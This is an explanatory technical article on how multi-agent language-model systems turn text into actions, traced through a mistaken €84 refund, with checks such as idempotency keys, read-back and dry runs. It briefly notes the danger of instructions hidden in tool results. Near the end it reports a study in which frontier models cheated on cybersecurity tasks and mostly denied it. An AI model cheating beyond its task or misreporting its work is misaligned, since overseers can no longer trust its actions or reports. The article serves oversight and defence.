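# Multi-agent AI systems built on language models: how text becomes action, where the chain fails and how to oversee it

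## What an agent system consists of

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, each built around a language model, that divide a task among themselves and act on the outside world through ordinary software. People use such systems to write code, search the web, answer customers and handle payments. The language model in each program produces only text. When a file changes or money leaves an account, other software has read that text and acted on it. When something goes wrong, it matters which part did what, so it helps to have a name for each.

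### The model and the software around it

A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text, one token at a time. A token is a short stretch of text, such as a word or part of a word, that the model processes as a number. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, software converts the incoming text into a list of integers that index the model's vocabulary, the model produces more integers, and software converts those back into text, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

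The context is all the text the model receives at one step: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, earlier messages and results. Every model has a maximum, its context window, and the model's own output counts towards it. Codex makes each request self-contained, so its software sends the whole conversation again every time, with the new material at the end. If the opening context is 1,000 tokens long and each step adds 500, the twentieth request carries 10,500 tokens, and the twenty requests together carry 115,000. The provider can reuse earlier computation for the part that has not changed, which keeps the cost down. The reused text still counts towards the context window, and when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

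A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search or a payment. The model requests it through a tool call, a piece of output in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its arguments. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the operation and sends the result back as more text. The model receives a description of the tool and later a result, but not the tool's code, so a payment tool with a bug looks the same in the context as a sound one, at least until a result comes back and possibly after that too.

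Some tools only fetch information. Others have side effects, meaning that calling them changes something in the world, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or paying a customer. A model can write "I have refunded the order" without using a tool, in which case no refund has been made.

The harness, which some engineers call the "scaffold", is the ordinary software that connects these pieces. It builds the context, reads the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, with tools, until the task is done or something stops it. In casual speech "the agent" often means just the model, which causes trouble when judging how well an agent works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

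A model can be separated from the application around it, but not cleanly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year and kept the surrounding application. Among that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and only 13% found the swap close to a change of settings. This is probably partly because models and applications are adapted to each other. Codex includes separate instructions for particular models, and Anthropic trains its models on certain standard tool descriptions, which the models then use more reliably than a developer's own equivalents.

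### How the loop took shape

The combination dates from the early 2020s. In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues) described a design that joined a language model to outside sources of knowledge and separate reasoning modules. That October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, with a deliberately crude Wikipedia tool that could search for a page, find a phrase on it or submit an answer. In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues) trained a model to put tool calls into its own text, using as training examples only calls whose results made the next words easier to predict.

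Toolformer shows the mechanism in its simplest form. In one of its examples, the model is partway through a sentence about a test that 400 of 1,400 participants passed. It writes a call to a calculator with the sum 400 / 1400, followed by an arrow. The arrow signals the software to interrupt the model, do the division, insert 0.29 into the text and let the model resume. The model then writes "29%" without doing any arithmetic, because it put the request in the right place and the text now contains the answer.

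In their tests Schick and colleagues allowed one such call per input, so that the model could not get stuck calling tools for ever. ReAct let the model act, read the result and act again, for up to seven steps on one set of questions, and present-day agents have this repeated form. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write it down in a way that comes, with slightly simpler lettering, to this:

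$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

At the start, the history $h$ contains the task. At step $t$, the model picks an action $a_t$ based on the history so far. The policy $\pi$ stands for whatever process turns the history into an action. The environment $E$, which consists of the tools and everything they reach, returns an observation $o_t$. The harness appends the action and observation to the history, an operation written as $\oplus$, and the next step starts from the longer history.

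Only $\pi$ is the language model. Ordinary software stores the history, runs the tool, adds the result and checks whether to repeat the loop. Programmers can read and test that software line by line, which they cannot do with $\pi$.

In Bolin's sample session, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first output includes a request to run a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's computer and adds the file's text to the conversation. The model then produces its next output, and this repeats until an output contains no tool call, only a message saying that the diagram is in place. The harness treats that as the end of the turn. The user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The harness adds the complaint to the history, and the loop starts again.

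Both $\pi(h)$ and $E(a)$ are simplifications. A harness usually has the model sample from several likely continuations, so two runs with the same history can produce different actions, which $\pi(h)$ doesn't show. Yao and colleagues write $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of an action given the context, which is more accurate. $E(a)$ leaves out the state of the world, which also affects the result of an action. A command that prints a file gives one result before an edit and another after it, and a second identical payment request may fail or may pay the customer twice.

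Models also write text that is not addressed to any tool. Yao and colleagues call such passages thoughts. A thought may be a plan, a note on what a search result means, or a decision to try another query. It does not change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the history and so influences every later step. If a thought is wrong, the model continues from text that contains the error.

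Observations also give a model facts it lacks, though the loop adds new ways to fail. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs on questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia page. When the model reasoned without tools, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures. With a Wikipedia tool, they accounted for none, but 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% from faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step. The model answered slightly fewer of these questions correctly with the tool (27.4%) than without it (29.4%), but the tool improved its results on a second test, which asked it to check factual claims.

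### The record of a run

The trace, also called the transcript or trajectory, is the full record of a run: the contexts, model outputs, tool calls, results and messages, in order. Early in a short run, the trace and the context hold nearly the same text, so they are easy to confuse. They differ once the harness shortens the history to fit the context window. The trace can then contain a detail that the model no longer receives, and a person reading the trace may wonder why the agent ignored it.

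The trace is also distinct from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluations, a flight-booking agent reports in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A run commonly ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call. That message is text like any other, and nothing in the loop forces it to match the outcome. A run can also end because it reaches an output length limit or the harness's step limit, in which case the work may be half done.

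### More than one agent

An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts. It has its own context and returns a result to the agent that started it. Other arrangements include groups of agents that message one another as equals.

Delegating to a subagent requires no new machinery. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents can work together efficiently as long as each can treat the others as tools, sending a prompt and receiving a response. In the orchestrator's loop, the assignment is an action $a$ and the subagent's answer is the observation $o$. Between the two, the subagent runs its own loop, perhaps for dozens of steps, with a separate history that begins with the orchestrator's assignment. The orchestrator's history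 contains the answer but, unless someone designed it otherwise, none of the steps that led to it. Likewise, the subagent cannot see the customer's original message if the orchestrator left it out of the assignment.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working example. A lead agent receives a question, makes a plan, saves the plan outside its context in case the context overflows, and starts several subagents on different aspects of the question. Each subagent searches the web and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and may start more subagents if there are gaps. Finally, another agent goes through the report and adds the sources.

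An orchestrator can be a language model or ordinary program code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the process as it goes. Code that always calls the same three agents in the same order is therefore a workflow. Kim and colleagues count a model that reviews its own answer within the same loop as one agent, however many times it does so.

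By late 2026, agents were filling shared carts on the food-delivery service DoorDash and working alongside staff in companies' Slack channels, two uses mentioned in *Worse Together* (2026) by Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues. On a much larger scale, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) by Zhang, Peng and colleagues.

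### Order 4417

Customer support is a more ordinary use. *Building effective agents*, by Anthropic, lists it as one of two especially promising uses, partly because software can issue a refund directly. An online shop might handle complaints with an orchestrator that receives the customer's message and can call on three subagents. One looks up orders, one works out what the shop's refund policy allows, and one makes payments.

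Order 4417 contains a lamp at €60 and a set of bulbs at €24. Only the bulbs arrived broken, so the refund should be €24, but the system refunds the full €84.

The refund equals the price of the whole order, €60 more than the customer should get. This is consistent with the system refunding every item, but it does not show where the mistake occurred. The system has four agents, each with a separate history. The orchestrator sends assignments to the subagents and receives their answers. The subagents rely on an order database, a policy document and a payment tool, each with its own code. An agent may have worked out the correct amount, €24, which was then lost before the payment, or no agent may ever have worked it out.

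## Following one action from the model's text to its effect

The shop's payment subagent refunds customers through one tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. It refunded €84 for order 4417. Several pieces of software handled that number between the model and the customer's bank account, and each checked only part of what it received.

### What the model receives

A developer describes a tool with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and the type of each one. The usual notation is JSON, a text format that writes data as labelled values inside braces. In the format for Anthropic's Claude models, the refund tool might look like this:

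```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer for one order. Check the refund policy before calling it. Include only the items that qualify, not the whole order. The payment is final.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. 4417"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount to pay, in euros"}
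    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The harness sends this definition along with the conversation, and the provider's software turns it into text for the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template, which opens with a sentence telling the model that it has tools, continues with formatting rules and the definitions, and then adds the developer's own instructions. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI similarly puts the definitions in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, so they take up room in the context window and the developer pays for them as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. A developer with more can let the model search for tools and load their definitions when it needs them, so the model may never receive the descriptions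 of some available tools.

The description matters more than documentation usually does, because the model has no other account of what the tool does. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information given to the model. Without the sentence about qualifying items, a model could reasonably read the description above to mean refunding a whole order.

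Nothing in this arrangement checks the tool's description against its code. If a programmer changes the payment code to count in cents and forgets to update the description, a call that follows the description and gives the amount as 24 pays the customer 24 cents.

### From tokens to a tool call

The model now writes its output token by token. By default it can call several tools, one or none. Both providers have a setting that forces a call, but it returns an error with Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If a shop using one of these models wants a policy lookup before every payment, it can ask for one in the instructions, which usually works. It can also have its own code do the lookup, which doesn't depend on the model.

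For order 4417, the output contains this block:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01R4417",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 84}
}
```

The `id` lets the harness match the result to the call later. The response also includes a stop reason, `tool_use`, which indicates that there is a call to run, so the harness doesn't have to infer from the model's prose whether to make a payment. When developers are writing code to extract a decision from free text, Anthropic advises making that decision a tool call instead.

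The provider produces the block from what the model wrote. Anthropic's template has the model write simple values as they are, and Anthropic's software finds them with pattern-matching rules. OpenAI delivers the arguments as a string of JSON, which the harness has to convert into data. These details rarely matter when investigating a wrong refund, but they mean that the JSON in a log is derived from the model's tokens and is not an exact record of them.

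### Constrained decoding

A model can produce a call that doesn't fit the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a number of passengers and may receive the word "two" or a "2" in quotation marks, either of which can crash the code behind the tool. Constrained decoding prevents this. The provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next. At every step it sets the probability of each token that would break the rules to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one again. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $V$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at this point, the new probability is

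$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in V} p(s)} \ \text{ if } t \in V, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model is writing its arguments as JSON and has just produced `"amount":`. For simplicity, assume that only three tokens can follow. One is a quotation mark, which would start a string, but the schema requires a number.

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
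|---|---|---|---|
| `24` | 0.50 | yes | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 |
| `84` | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| `"` | 0.20 | no | 0 |

The correct amount is still five-thirds as likely as the wrong one, but the probability of 84 has risen from 30% to 37.5%, because the schema requires only a number and 84 is one. The constraint can even make the right amount less likely overall. If the quotation mark would always have led to `"24"`, the model would have written 24, as a number or a string, 70% of the time without the constraint, compared with 62.5% with it. The technique is still useful, since a fifth of the calls would otherwise have had the wrong type. But a call's valid form is no evidence that its amount is correct, because the constraint doesn't take the order, the broken bulbs or the refund policy into account.

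Stricter schemas help only a little. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a schema can set minimum and maximum values, except for fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a customer's data. Claude's API rejects schemas that contain these limits, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, so developers have to enforce them in their own code. In either case, €84 would be allowed under a fixed maximum of €100 or a maximum equal to the order total, which is €84.

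The guarantee of form also has gaps. A model may refuse a request, in which case the refusal takes precedence over the schema, or it may reach its output limit halfway through a call. Claude may also return a listed option with different capitalization without triggering an error. If the refund tool had a `reason` argument with the option "Damaged item", the model could write "Damaged Item", and code that looks for an exact match would miss it. Developers also have to check that the constraint is on. If they leave the setting out, the newer of OpenAI's two interfaces tries to adapt the schema and falls back to best effort if it can't, while the older one doesn't apply the constraint.

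Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" as a benefit of strict mode. Apart from the exceptions above, this is true of the arguments' types, but it is bad advice for their values. A developer who applies it to the refund amount will leave that amount unchecked.

Removing arguments is often better than constraining them. In OpenAI's example of a refund tool, if the application already has the order number, the model should call `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and code should supply the number. A tool could likewise calculate the refund amount by taking a list of damaged items, looking up their prices and adding them. The model could still pick the wrong items, but it could no longer add the prices incorrectly.

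### Running the tool

The harness takes the name and arguments out of the block and decides what to do with them. Reduced to a few lines of Python, its part looks like this:

```python
if call.name == "issue_refund":
    args = check_schema(call.input)     # right fields, right types?
    check_permission(call.name, args)   # may this agent do this?
    result = issue_refund(args["order_id"], args["amount"])
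```

No money moves until the last line runs. Until then the call is only text, and the harness can reject it, change it or hold it for a person to approve. After that, stopping the agent won't bring the €84 back. The schema check passes the call because it has a string and a number in the right places. The permission check applies whatever rules the shop has written, and a rule such as "no refunds over €100 without approval" would also allow this refund.

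Inside `issue_refund`, ordinary code sends a request to the payment company without checking whether the amount is right. Programmers write such functions assuming that the caller has already calculated what to pay, which was safe when the caller was another piece of tested code.

The harness can't inspect or block calls to some tools before they run. Anthropic runs web searches and certain other tools on its own servers, and the developer's software usually receives the call and its result together. The developer can still decide in advance whether to offer such a tool.

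### The result and the decision to stop

The harness wraps whatever the function returned in another block and sends it to the model with the conversation so far:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01R4417",
  "content": "Paid EUR 84.00 to the card used for order 4417."
}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an optional field, `is_error`, that marks a failed call. It would be absent here because the payment went through. The tool's programmer decides what the result contains. If the function had returned only "done", the model's only source for the amount would have been its own earlier call. In Anthropic's format, the result also has the same role label as the customer's messages, which is one reason instructions hidden in a result can be dangerous.

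The model then either calls another tool or writes a closing message such as "I have refunded €84". The harness repeats the loop for as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`. The other stop reasons in Anthropic's documentation mean quite different things:

- `end_turn`: the model finished its message without asking for a tool.
- `max_tokens`: the output reached its length limit, perhaps in the middle of a call.
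- `stop_sequence`: the model wrote a piece of text that the developer had chosen as a stopping point.
- `refusal`: the model declined the request.
- `pause_turn`: the loop on Anthropic's servers reached its own limit on repetitions, and the harness has to send the conversation back for the work to continue.

A harness that treats every stop reason except `tool_use` as success will report half-finished work as finished. Stop reasons contain no information about the customer or the money, so a run that refunds €84 ends with the same `end_turn` as one that refunds €24. When a run ends at the harness's own step limit, the last stop reason is still `tool_use`.

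### Several calls at once

A model can put more than one call into a single output. OpenAI recommends that developers always assume there may be several, and offers a setting that limits the model to one. Suppose the payment subagent issues two calls together, one for €24 and one for €60. It writes both before it has the result of either, so a warning in the first result, such as "customer has now received the full amount due", comes too late to affect the second call. Someone reading the trace from top to bottom could easily think that the model ignored the warning. The identifiers connect each result to its call, but the harness has to record when it ran each call to show their order.

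### Code that calls many tools

A model can also write a program and submit it as a single call. OpenAI supports this through custom tools, which accept free text instead of arguments that follow a schema, and gives an example of a tool that runs any Python code it receives. If the environment that runs the code also makes the shop's functions available, the model might write this:

```python
order = get_order("4417")
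amount = sum(item["price"] for item in order["items"])
issue_refund("4417", amount)
```

This program refunds €84 because it adds up every item in the order instead of only the damaged ones. The number 84 appears nowhere in the model's output. The trace contains one call to a code tool, although `get_order` and `issue_refund` both ran, and the order details may never have entered the model's context. To find out what happened, an inspector needs those two tools' own records or has to work through the program by hand.

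On the other hand, a reader can see the program's method. The mistake is in the second line, where anyone who reads Python can find it, whereas an ordinary call contains only `84`, with no clue to where the number came from. Longer programs quickly lose this advantage, especially when loops and conditions determine which payments are made.

Constrained decoding only partly carries over to custom tools. A developer can supply a grammar that keeps the text within a chosen format, but OpenAI warns that the model can still produce output that is syntactically valid but wrong in meaning.

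### Screenshots and clicks

Some systems an agent needs to use have no tool interface, only a screen meant for people. An agent can operate these through computer use, in which the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model requests an action such as clicking or typing, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot. In Claude's version, the actions are ordinary tool calls with names such as `screenshot` and `navigate`, and their results contain text and images. Anthropic does not offer strict mode for them.

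For an inspector, the main drawback of a click is that its coordinates don't identify the action. An inspector can understand `issue_refund` with an amount of 84 on its own, but a click 640 pixels across and 410 down could have been on "Refund item", "Refund order" or "Cancel". Only the screenshot the model had just received can show which, and even that may not match what the click landed on if the page was still loading. There is also no `amount` argument to check, because the amount is a number that the model typed into a box or that the shop's website filled in automatically.

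### Tools reached through the Model Context Protocol

The tools described so far belong to the shop, but many agents also use tools that other companies run. Most do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for listing and calling tools. MCP is meant to connect AI applications to tools, data and services (Jones, 2026). A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the part of the harness that contacts it is the client. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

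The current version is 2026-07-28, named after its release date. The maintainers are aiming for March 30, 2027 for the next one, according to the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). In the current version, the refund call would look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 84},
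    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The harness builds this message from the language model's tool call, so a complete record has the same arguments in both the call and the message. If they differ, the harness probably caused the difference.

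The 2026-07-28 version removed sessions. Every request now carries its own version and client identity, so an inspector can understand a single logged request on its own, but can no longer use a session identifier to group related requests. A server that needs to keep state between calls now gives the model a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This handle appears in the trace, whereas the old session state did not.

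A server can respond to a call by asking for more input, such as confirmation from the user. The client then sends the original call again with the answer attached. One refund can therefore produce two nearly identical requests, which look like a double payment to anyone who doesn't notice the answer in the second. The tool's name now also appears in a header outside the message body, so a company's network gateway can log that an agent called `issue_refund` without reading the amount. Such a log is useful for counting refunds but can't be used to find a wrong amount.

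The Model Context Protocol project is phasing out the protocol's built-in logging feature. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months after the July release, but the project tells developers not to adopt it in new software, so they will need to get their records from the client, the server or the network between them.

Whoever runs an outside server supplies the descriptions of its tools. Clients may keep a copy of the tool list for a period the server suggests, so the model can receive a description that the server has since changed. Under the specification, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but the developer decides how the interface allows this.

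### A call that starts another agent

A call to a subagent leaves little in the orchestrator's trace. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the call appears as one line with the subagent's name and a short description of the task, according to Anthropic's guide to subagents. To see what the subagent did before answering, an inspector needs the subagent's own trace.

The schema puts few constraints on an assignment to a subagent. `issue_refund` requires an order number and an amount, but an assignment is mostly free text, and its schema requires only a string. Constrained decoding guarantees that the orchestrator sends a string, but not that the string includes the detail that only the bulbs arrived broken.

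A Claude Code subagent normally runs on the same model as the conversation that started it, but the developer can set a different one in the subagent's definition, and the orchestrator's model can specify one in the call. To repeat a run, an inspector therefore needs a trace that records each agent's model.

### When the context fills up

A harness working with a context window of 100,000 tokens might shorten the conversation when the context reaches 80,000. If instructions and tool descriptions take up 6,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the context reaches that limit after 37 steps. The harness might then have a model summarise the 74,000 tokens of conversation in 3,000, about 4% of the length. The next context starts at 9,000 tokens and has room for another 35 steps before it must be shortened again. This time the model summarises its earlier summary along with the new material.

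Simpler harnesses delete the oldest messages, or keep the calls and delete their bulky results. The model can sometimes recover what was deleted by calling the tool again, which is harmless for a search but not for a payment. If the harness deletes both the refund call and its result, nothing in the context shows that the customer has already received the money.

A summary fails differently, because it can replace a precise statement with a false or vague one. "The bulbs in order 4417 arrived broken, the lamp is fine" may turn into "customer reports damage to order 4417". The model writes the summary as a likely continuation of the text, and harnesses generally don't check it against the original. Every later step then works from the vague sentence, and a refund of €84 is a sensible response to it. A summary can also leave out a handle, the identifier that a server gave the model, and the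 model then loses its connection to that piece of work.

A full context is unlikely to have caused the problem with order 4417, since a refund takes only a few steps. It is a more plausible cause if the shop keeps one agent running through a whole day of complaints. To check, an inspector needs both the original conversation and the shortened version that the model received, so the harness has to save the original before replacing it. The shop's own logs may not contain the full conversation. For example, one of OpenAI's code examples sends only the newest tool result and the previous response's identifier, and leaves the earlier conversation on OpenAI's side.

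### The links in the chain

The table follows the refund from description to closing message. The shortening of the context is listed last because it can happen between any two steps.

| Link | What it takes on trust | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | That the wording matches the tool's code | The definition, if the harness logs whole requests |
| Context | That instructions, messages and earlier results are correct and complete | The full text of the request, though many logs keep only the new part |
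| Model output | Whatever the context contains | The text and the call, with its identifier; a reason for the amount only if the model wrote one |
| Constrained decoding | That the schema asks for the right thing | The strict setting in the request, and nothing about the individual call |
| Parsing and schema check | That a value of the right type is the right value | An error if the check fails, often nothing if it passes |
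| Permission check | That the rules cover the case and the arguments are honest | The decision, if the harness logs it |
| Tool code | That the caller chose the correct order and amount | The tool's own log and the payment company's transaction record |
| Tool result | That the tool reports accurately what it did | The result, with the identifier of its call |
| Stopping | That a closing message means the task is done | The stop reason and the last message |
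| Shortening of the context | That the summary keeps what later steps will need | The summary; the original only if the harness saved it |

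## Checking tool calls and confirming their results

The €84 refund for order 4417 passed the schema and permission checks because neither compares the amount with anything outside the call. A second source, such as the list of damaged items or the payment company's records, could catch the mistake. The source needed depends on the kind of mistake, and a single agent can make several kinds between choosing a tool and closing the task.

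In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) of the software company Salesforce measured how often agents make them by running sixteen systems on 555 business tasks, such as bookings, payments and complaints. A language model played the customer, and every run began with a fresh copy of invented company records. A run succeeds only if it meets every condition set for its task. These conditions may cover the calls the agent has to make, their arguments and order, the content of its replies, the final state of the records, and anything it must leave alone.

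### Mistakes in the call

Suppose the shop also has a tool called `issue_store_credit`, and the agent uses it for a customer who asked for money back. The trace contains a valid call and no error, so the mistake is easy to miss unless someone compares the trace with the customer's message. Code can catch the mistake if the task's requirements are available as data. For example, once the policy lookup returns "refund", the harness can reject any call to `issue_store_credit`.

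Calls that didn't match the required ones were the largest group of failures for all sixteen systems in CRM-Agent-Bench, accounting for 54 to 157 tasks per system. The group includes required calls that the agent never made as well as wrong choices of tool, and the scoring software assigns a run with several faults to this group before any other. Sometimes the model doesn't have the right tool available. In the agent that Banerjee and colleagues used, a classifier reads each customer message and selects one group of tools to give the model. If it selects the wrong group, the error shows up in the tool list sent to the model, not in the model's output.

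A valid call with wrong arguments shows up only beside earlier entries in the trace. For order 4417, the order lookup lists a lamp and a set of bulbs, the customer's message mentions broken bulbs, and the amount covers both items. The harness can make the same comparison before it pays:

```python
damaged = damaged_items("4417")                       # ["bulbs"]
expected = sum(price("4417", item) for item in damaged)   # 24
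if args["amount"] != expected:
    return error("Amount does not match the damaged items")
```

This check works if `damaged_items` reads a form that the customer filled in. If an agent compiled the list of damaged items from a summary that mentioned only "damage to order 4417", the list may contain both items, in which case the check will approve €84.

A model can also call a tool that doesn't exist. This is one of the easier mistakes to detect, because the harness finds no function with that name and returns an error. Banerjee and colleagues counted only 27 cases in 8,880 runs, about 0.3%. An invented result is harder to spot. The model might write "Refund confirmed, reference R-20931" when no tool returned that reference. Real results arrive in their own blocks, so code can search those blocks for every reference number in the closing message and hold the message back if one is missing.

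### Ignored errors and old information

When a tool rejects a call, the harness adds the rejection to the context, but the model may continue as if the call had worked. In the trace, an ignored error appears as a failed result followed by a step that depends on the call having succeeded. Banerjee and colleagues count a required call only if the tool carried it out, but they count a forbidden call against the agent even if the tool rejected it.

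Some failures don't carry an error flag. A payment tool might return "status: pending", which a model can easily treat as success. The harness can keep a list of side effects that still lack confirmation and mark the run complete only when the list is empty. This doesn't fix an unresolved payment, but it keeps the payment from going unnoticed if the model's final message doesn't mention it.

Errors caused by old information leave even fewer signs in the trace. Suppose the agent looks up order 4417 at 10:00 and finds no refund. At 10:02 an employee refunds the bulbs by phone, and at 10:05 the agent refunds them again. Every line in the agent's trace was correct when the harness recorded it. To find the problem, an inspector would need the times of the entries and the shop's own records.

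Looking up the order again just before paying makes this less likely, though the employee could still act between the lookup and the payment. A version number can prevent that. If the order is at version 7 when the agent reads it, the harness sends "7" with the refund request. If the employee's refund has since raised the version to 8, the shop's software refuses the request and returns the current record. The software has to compare the version and record the new refund as one indivisible step, or two requests could both pass the comparison.

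### Why an agent's report of success is weak evidence

The last mistake an agent can make in a run is to present unfinished work as finished in its closing message. If it says it issued a refund but never requested one, the trace contains no call to `issue_refund`. If it completed only one of two required refunds, a reader has to compare the number completed with the number required.

CRM-Agent-Bench gives some idea of how often agents reply well but do the work badly. In 5,592 runs, the agent's replies met all the conditions on their content. In 650 of those runs, nearly 12%, the agent failed some other condition, and a shop that judged its agents only by their messages to customers would have missed these failures. The agent omitted a required operation or didn't repeat it often enough in 508 of the 650 runs. It used wrong arguments in 399, so at least 257 runs had both faults.

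The model writes its closing message from the same context that produced the mistake. If a summary left out that only the bulbs broke, the model can report an €84 refund as correct with no sign that anything is wrong. It has no separate view of the customer's bank account. Having it check its own work helps only if the check adds new information, such as the result of a fresh lookup.

Asking the agent whether it followed the rules isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model reviewed the full record of each run to find such cases.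 Because it can miss some, the Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

### A refund that succeeds without a confirmation

A tool can also do its work while the agent's context shows a failure. Suppose the payment subagent requests the right amount, €24, for order 4417, but the payment company's confirmation gets lost on the way back. The harness waits 30 seconds and then gives the model an error.

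| Time | Event | Total paid | Results in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness sends a refund request for €24 | €0 | None |
| 2 s | The payment company pays, but its confirmation gets lost | €24 | None |
| 30 s | The harness stops waiting | €24 | Timeout error |
| 33 s | The model calls the tool again | €24 | Timeout error |
| 35 s | The company pays again and its confirmation arrives | €48 | Timeout error, then "Paid EUR 24.00" |

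The agent then tells the customer that it has refunded €24, which is a fair reading of its context, but the customer has received €48. A rule that refunds may not exceed the order total wouldn't have prevented this, because €48 is less than the order total of €84.

A timeout doesn't show whether the call succeeded. Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds a month, each for €24, and 50 of them time out. The payment went through in 30 of those cases and failed in the other 20. If the agent always retries, 30 customers receive double refunds and the shop loses €720. If it never retries, 20 customers don't receive their refunds.

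An idempotency key solves this problem. The harness attaches this identifier to a request so that repeating the request has no further effect. For example, the harness might send the key `case-902-bulbs` with the first request. The payment company pays €24 and stores the key with the result. When the second request arrives with the same key, the company finds the stored result and returns "Paid EUR 24.00" without paying again. If the first request never reached the company, there is no stored result, and the retry makes the payment. The agent can therefore retry all 50 timeouts, which pays the 20 unpaid customers without paying the other 30 twice.

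The key has to identify the refund itself, for example by combining the complaint number with the items. If the lamp turns out to be broken a week later, that refund then gets its own key. Programmers often create a new random key for each tool call instead, which protects against the harness resending that call. But in the table the model made a new call, with a new identifier and therefore a new key, so the company would pay twice.

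The key should not include the amount. Otherwise a retry for €84 would look like a different refund from the original €24, and the company would pay both. If the amount is left out, the company can detect a repeated key with a different amount and return an error.

The payment company must also reserve each key before paying, so that two simultaneous requests with the same key can't both trigger a payment, and keep the key for longer than any agent might go on retrying. Some systems don't accept keys, including most websites that an agent operates by clicking. On these, the agent's best option after a timeout is to check for an existing refund before trying again, and to wait if the payment might still be in progress.

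### Reading back the result

Reading back means looking up the changed state after an action and comparing it with what should be there. For the double refund, the harness would fetch all refunds on order 4417 from the payment company and add them up. It needs the total because a check that only looked for a refund of €24 would find two and pass.

In a similar case in CRM-Agent-Bench, an agent processed the same $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its calls and their order all passed their checks. Only the check on the final records caught the duplicate, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

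The expected value should come from outside the agent's call. If the agent requests €84 and the payment company pays €84, comparing the two confirms that the tool worked but misses the original mistake in order 4417. Comparing the payment with the price of the damaged items would catch it.

A read-back can also be wrong if it happens too soon. Many systems keep several copies of their data, and a copy may take seconds to receive an update. An agent that checks too early may not see the refund it just issued and may issue another. The agent should read from the main record, or the harness should repeat the read for a while before treating the refund as missing.

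Reading back catches a mistake after the money has moved. A trial run, or dry run, can catch it beforehand, because the tool returns what it would do without doing it. For order 4417, it might return "Would refund EUR 84.00: lamp 60.00, bulbs 24.00". The model, any checking code and a person who has to approve the payment can then see that the refund would include the lamp. A trial run before a database deletion would return the number of records that would be deleted.

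The real run has to match the trial. If the model writes a new call after the trial, it can change the arguments, and the data may have changed too. A safer tool stores the proposed action during the trial and returns an identifier for it. The second call then contains only that identifier, and the tool rejects the call if the data has changed since the trial.

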